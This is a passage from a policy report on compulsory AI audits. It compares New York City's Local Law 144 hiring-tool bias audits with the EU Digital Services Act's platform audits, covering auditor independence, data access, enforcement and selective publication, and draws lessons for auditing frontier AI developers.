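- What else does her firm sell to the department or to the model's supplier, and what does it hope to sell? A firm that built one of the chatbot's guardrails shouldn't audit the chatbot.
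- How much of the firm's income would come from this client? At 5%, the firm can afford an argument. At 60%, it probably can't.
- Does any payment wait until the client "accepts" the report? If so, the fee depends on the result in practice, whatever the contract states elsewhere.
- Which people will do the work, what systems like this one have they examined, and when did they last work for the client? The contract can also bar them from joining the client for a year, which AB 1405 doesn't.
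- May the auditor interview staff without their managers, and publish what she learns without naming them?
- What may the client remove from the report, and who settles a dispute? A retired judge or another auditor could read the disputed passage in confidence. The auditor should always be free to disclose that something is missing and how much her conclusion depends on it.
- Who receives the report first? If senior officials get it at the same time as the product team, nobody can soften it on the way up.
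- What happens if the client ends the contract early? The auditor should be allowed to announce that it did, and to publish the findings she had already reached.

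## What happened where audits became compulsory

Illinois won't require audits of AI developers until 2028, but two older laws provide evidence on how companies and auditors behave once audits are compulsory. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Few employers there have published an audit, and nobody can tell how many of the others were required to. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which is separate from the AI Act, requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, and the first reports came out in late 2024. Nearly all the platforms have published an audit, but their auditors often declined to judge whether they had met the most contested duties.

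### What New York's law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. They must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law places no duties on the tool's vendor. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since few vendors are likely to be based there. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

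The auditor checks whether the tool favours applicants of one sex, race or ethnicity by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The result is the group's impact ratio. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 36 of 180 women (20%), the ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and warrants investigation. The tool would have had to select at least 44 women to reach 0.8.

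The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67, keep using the tool unchanged and still comply. But other laws against discrimination still apply, and a published 0.67 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant's lawyer build a case. An employer with a bad result therefore has a reason to hide it. The city can fine an employer at most $547,500 for a violation that lasts all year, while a lawsuit could cost far more.

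Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). This can miss disparities among the top scorers. If 104 of 200 men and 96 of 200 women score above the median, the ratio is a healthy 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 40 applicants, 28 men and 12 women, the ratio of interview rates, which is what matters to applicants, is 0.43.

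### 18 audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13 (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

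The other 253 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If two employers use the same software, and one gives the score 60% of the weight in its decisions while the other weighs it equally with an interview, only the first needs an audit. Each employer judges for itself which description fits, and applicants can't see the weights.

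Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer may use no such tool, consider its tool exempt, not know about the law, or be withholding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York, which a count of published audits wouldn't show. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures could differ for jobs such as warehouse or restaurant work.

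Some employers probably hid bad results. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. The pattern fits selective publication but can't prove it, because the unpublished audits aren't available to compare.

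The numbers seem to be low mainly because employers can decide for themselves whether they are covered. Groves and colleagues found that civil society groups had warned about the words "substantially assist" before the rules became final, while industry groups wanted to keep them. Wright and colleagues would instead define the covered tools by their purpose, so that any software that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, however much weight the employer says it gives the result.

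### What the auditors had to work with

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. A common problem was getting data, which the employer had to obtain from a vendor with no duty to provide it. Nondisclosure agreements sometimes got in the way. The city gave little guidance on which data to use, and one auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that would give "stellar results".

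Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules forbid this. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the US population is about half female. If it assumed the same split among the people its tool selected, the impact ratio would be 1 regardless of whom the tool selected.

The auditors also disagreed about what independence meant. Some thought they could advise a client on fixing its tool and still audit it, while others thought giving advice disqualified them. A few employers had another internal department do the audit and described the result as independent.

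Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This share isn't directly comparable with the nine ratios out of 386, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, for each sex, racial group and combination of the two, so a few low ratios can affect many audits.

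Missing information was a bigger problem than low ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and auditors leave these people out of the calculation. Suppose another 40 people applied in the earlier example without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for women would be 36 out of 220, and the ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.55. If the tool selected all 40, the ratio would rise to 1.15. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

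The weakest audits had little connection with real hiring. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too little data of its own, and one auditor used a random number generator to invent applicants' scores. Another declared that tools had "passed" although most of the applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the old one.

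Goodman predicted in 2024 that audit requirements would help the AI auditing profession mature. New York's law created a market for audits, and 11 auditors produced the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. But clients had little reason to pay for a thorough audit, because a superficial one satisfied the law and the city rarely checked.

### A city that waited for complaints

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". The city mostly waited for complaints, so the Comptroller's staff called its 311 helpline with test complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their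 firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits.

The city had also looked at 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. The 32 came from researchers' lists of companies that had published audits, so even this review covered only companies that had made some effort to comply. The city had not looked for employers that used a covered tool and published nothing.

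Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave the city no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the city had this power and seldom used it. The city replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Better complaint handling will rarely help applicants who can't see how an employer uses a tool, because they will seldom have grounds to complain.

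The department has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes more aggressive enforcement, with more money and staff, under Commissioner Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that the city was developing a strategy to regulate AI's effects on workers and consumers. It isn't clear yet how much of this effort will go into hiring audits. More inspectors would help most if they also looked for employers that have published nothing.

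Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues think its design makes this impossible to find out, because researchers can't tell which employers use the tools or what the unpublished audits contain.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

The DSA's audit duty covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates them, so a company can't exempt itself by reinterpreting a definition. The duty covered 25 services in its second year. Two of them, Temu and XNXX, had published no audit by December 2025, which anyone could find by comparing the list of designated services with the published audits.

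These audits are far broader than New York's. Auditors must judge with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether the company has met all its DSA obligations, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). The obligations range from answering users' complaints promptly to assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as disinformation. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) states that the auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them.

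KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is an interested party because it itself audits platforms under the DSA.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments overall | 1 | 1 |
| Positive overall | 0 | 1 |
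| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Opinions on single obligations that were negative | 11% | 6% |

A service can meet most of its obligations and still get a negative overall opinion, so the overall opinions look worse than those on individual obligations. In the second round, 79% of these individual opinions were positive.

Auditors were most willing to fail a platform on duties they could check against records. One such duty requires platforms to tell anyone who reports illegal content promptly what they decided and how to contest the decision. The share of negative opinions on this duty rose from 15% in the first round to 43% in the second. On the duty to identify systemic risks, only 5% of second-round opinions were negative, and in another 18% of cases the auditor reached no conclusion.

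### Skipped duties and borrowed definitions

Most of the large social media platforms chose one of the Big Four accounting firms as their auditor. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, criticises these firms' first reports as repetitive and unambitious. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including those on systemic risk and the protection of children, because the Commission was investigating the company and might find contrary evidence. KPMG skipped six provisions for TikTok. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this. He notes that EY also said Facebook had cooperated fully, so a lack of access can't explain the gaps. The auditors may have feared that the Commission would later contradict them, but they left out the duties on which the public most needed a second opinion.

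Auditors also avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out legal interpretation, and EY let Meta define ambiguous terms. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's own threshold starts at seven violations in a year, which leads to a 24-hour block in the country concerned. An auditor who accepts this threshold without question checks only whether Facebook follows its own interpretation of the law. Holznagel considers the threshold lenient, though he credits the audit with making it public.

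The EU's detailed audit rules are partly responsible, because they let auditors take a platform's own benchmarks into account. Accountants can also reasonably say that interpreting a statute is a job for courts. Holznagel replies that nobody can assess compliance with a law without deciding what it means, and that some disagreement between auditors would be healthy.

When auditors are reluctant to interpret the law, their reports can omit a problem that any user could notice. The platforms must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram users couldn't turn profiling off permanently, but EY's audit didn't mention this. In its report on YouTube, EY also states that it gives no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. Holznagel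 calls this a white flag, since the algorithms that choose what people see are a main source of the risks the law addresses.

FTI Consulting's first-round audit of X was unusually probing. FTI examined the risk duties even though the Commission was investigating them, and wrote that it had seen no evidence of robust and effective risk assessments. It also ran readability tests on X's terms of service and disclosed the benchmark it used. According to KPMG's analysis of the first round, only the reports on X and Wikipedia didn't follow ISAE 3000, the accountants' usual assurance standard.

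DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X then hired another firm, BDO. X may have had other reasons for the change, but other auditors will have noticed that it replaced the most critical one. By KPMG's count, X received no negative opinion on any single obligation in the second round. In December 2025, weeks after the second-round audit reports came out, the Commission fined X, partly because its public archive of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to access. The audit and the Commission's case may have covered different periods, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

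Auditors were also inconsistent with each other in the second round. X's auditor gave it a negative overall opinion because so many Commission investigations were open. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram cited the same reason for giving no overall opinion. A reader who compared only the overall opinions would think that X had done worse.

### What researchers and the Commission made of the reports

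Zornetta (2026) studied all 19 first-round audit reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' disclosures about themselves. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* is more positive, describing the reports and the companies' own assessments as the most comprehensive and independent analysis of the platforms so far. Both views are reasonable, because outsiders previously had very little information, and even a cautious audit made companies' internal definitions public.

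The European Commission's response is harder to judge. In its rules for the audits, it said it expected the findings to "meaningfully inform" its supervision. KPMG counts 15 investigations and traces them to answers to 58 formal requests for information. Three had ended by January 2026, two with binding commitments and one with the fine on X. The audits may have helped the Commission decide what to ask, but its officials investigated for themselves. DSA Observatory questions how seriously they take the audits.

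The drop in negative opinions from 11% to 6% is also ambiguous. Platforms had a year to fix what the first auditors criticised, and some did. But four services were new to the second round, at least one platform had changed its auditor, and auditors may have become more lenient. For the duties on recommendation algorithms, negative opinions fell to zero from between 13% and 25%. KPMG presents this as a marked improvement, although auditors still wanted platforms to better explain how their algorithms weigh different factors.

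### The two laws compared

| | New York's Local Law 144 | EU's Digital Services Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Each employer judges whether its tool counts | The Commission designates services with 45 million or more monthly users |
| Criteria | One statistic, with no pass mark | Every obligation in the law, many of them open to interpretation |
| Access | The vendor holds much of the data and has no duty to share it | The platform must give the auditor all relevant data |
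| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | The audit report, with sensitive passages removed |
| Enforcement | A city department that relied on complaints | The Commission, with its own investigations and fines |

The EU did better on scope, access and enforcement, but New York did better on criteria, since two honest auditors with the same complete data should calculate nearly the same impact ratio. In practice, the ratios were less consistent. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor compares every group with the most selected one, yet Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison.

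### Lessons for audits of frontier developers

The clearest lesson is that a law should use facts an outsider can check to decide who needs an audit. Illinois relies on revenue and on the computing used for training, which are much harder to reinterpret than "substantially assist". But each company calculates its own computing total, and one that arrives at slightly less than 10^26 operations would have no reason to tell anyone. A public list of covered developers, like the EU's list of platforms, would at least let outsiders notice a missing audit.

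The problem of auditors adopting their clients' definitions will probably recur, because frontier developers write the safety frameworks that their auditors check. If the auditor of release C had followed EY's approach, she would have accepted that a preview isn't a release and found nothing wrong. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by defining the main terms, or by requiring auditors to state their own interpretation wherever it differs from the client's. They could also specify that a government investigation doesn't excuse an auditor from assessing a duty. Otherwise an auditor might decline to examine how a developer contains its models just when a serious incident has prompted an inquiry.

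Gerchick and colleagues recommend that companies submit every audit to a public archive run by the enforcing agency and keep old versions available. This would work just as well for AI developers and would cost little because there are so few of them.

New York's problem with access affects deployers more than developers. An employer that rents hiring software, like the benefits department that rents its language model, may need its supplier's help to answer an auditor's questions. The duty to provide access therefore has to apply to whoever holds the data. A frontier developer holds the evidence itself, so a law can order it to provide access, as the DSA does for platforms.

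Catastrophic risk has no equivalent of the impact ratio, which an auditor can calculate from records of whom a tool selected. There are no comparable records for estimating whether a model would cause a pandemic. A law that required frontier developers to report one simple number would probably choose an unsuitable one, such as a benchmark score that is a poor measure of misuse risk. The DSA's auditors had a similar difficulty with systemic risk and checked procedures instead. Auditors of frontier developers are likely to do the same unless the law requires them to judge whether those procedures are adequate and they have the technical staff to do so.

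Audits of frontier developers are easier to oversee than those of New York's employers because there are only a few developers, compared with thousands of employers. A small office could read every audit in full and question every auditor. But with so few clients, losing one would hurt an auditor more, and X's change of auditor suggests that this risk is real.

The biggest difference is in the harms. Biased hiring software affects people every day, so an enforcer that starts late can still prevent much of the damage, and applicants who suspect unfairness can complain. A regulator can't wait for complaints about a model that might help kill thousands of people. Outsiders are also less likely to catch a careless auditor. Students could search employers' websites and campaigners could try Facebook's feed setting, but neither can test an unreleased model. A regulator would therefore have to repeat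 some of the auditor's work itself, as the Comptroller's staff did with the 32 companies in New York.
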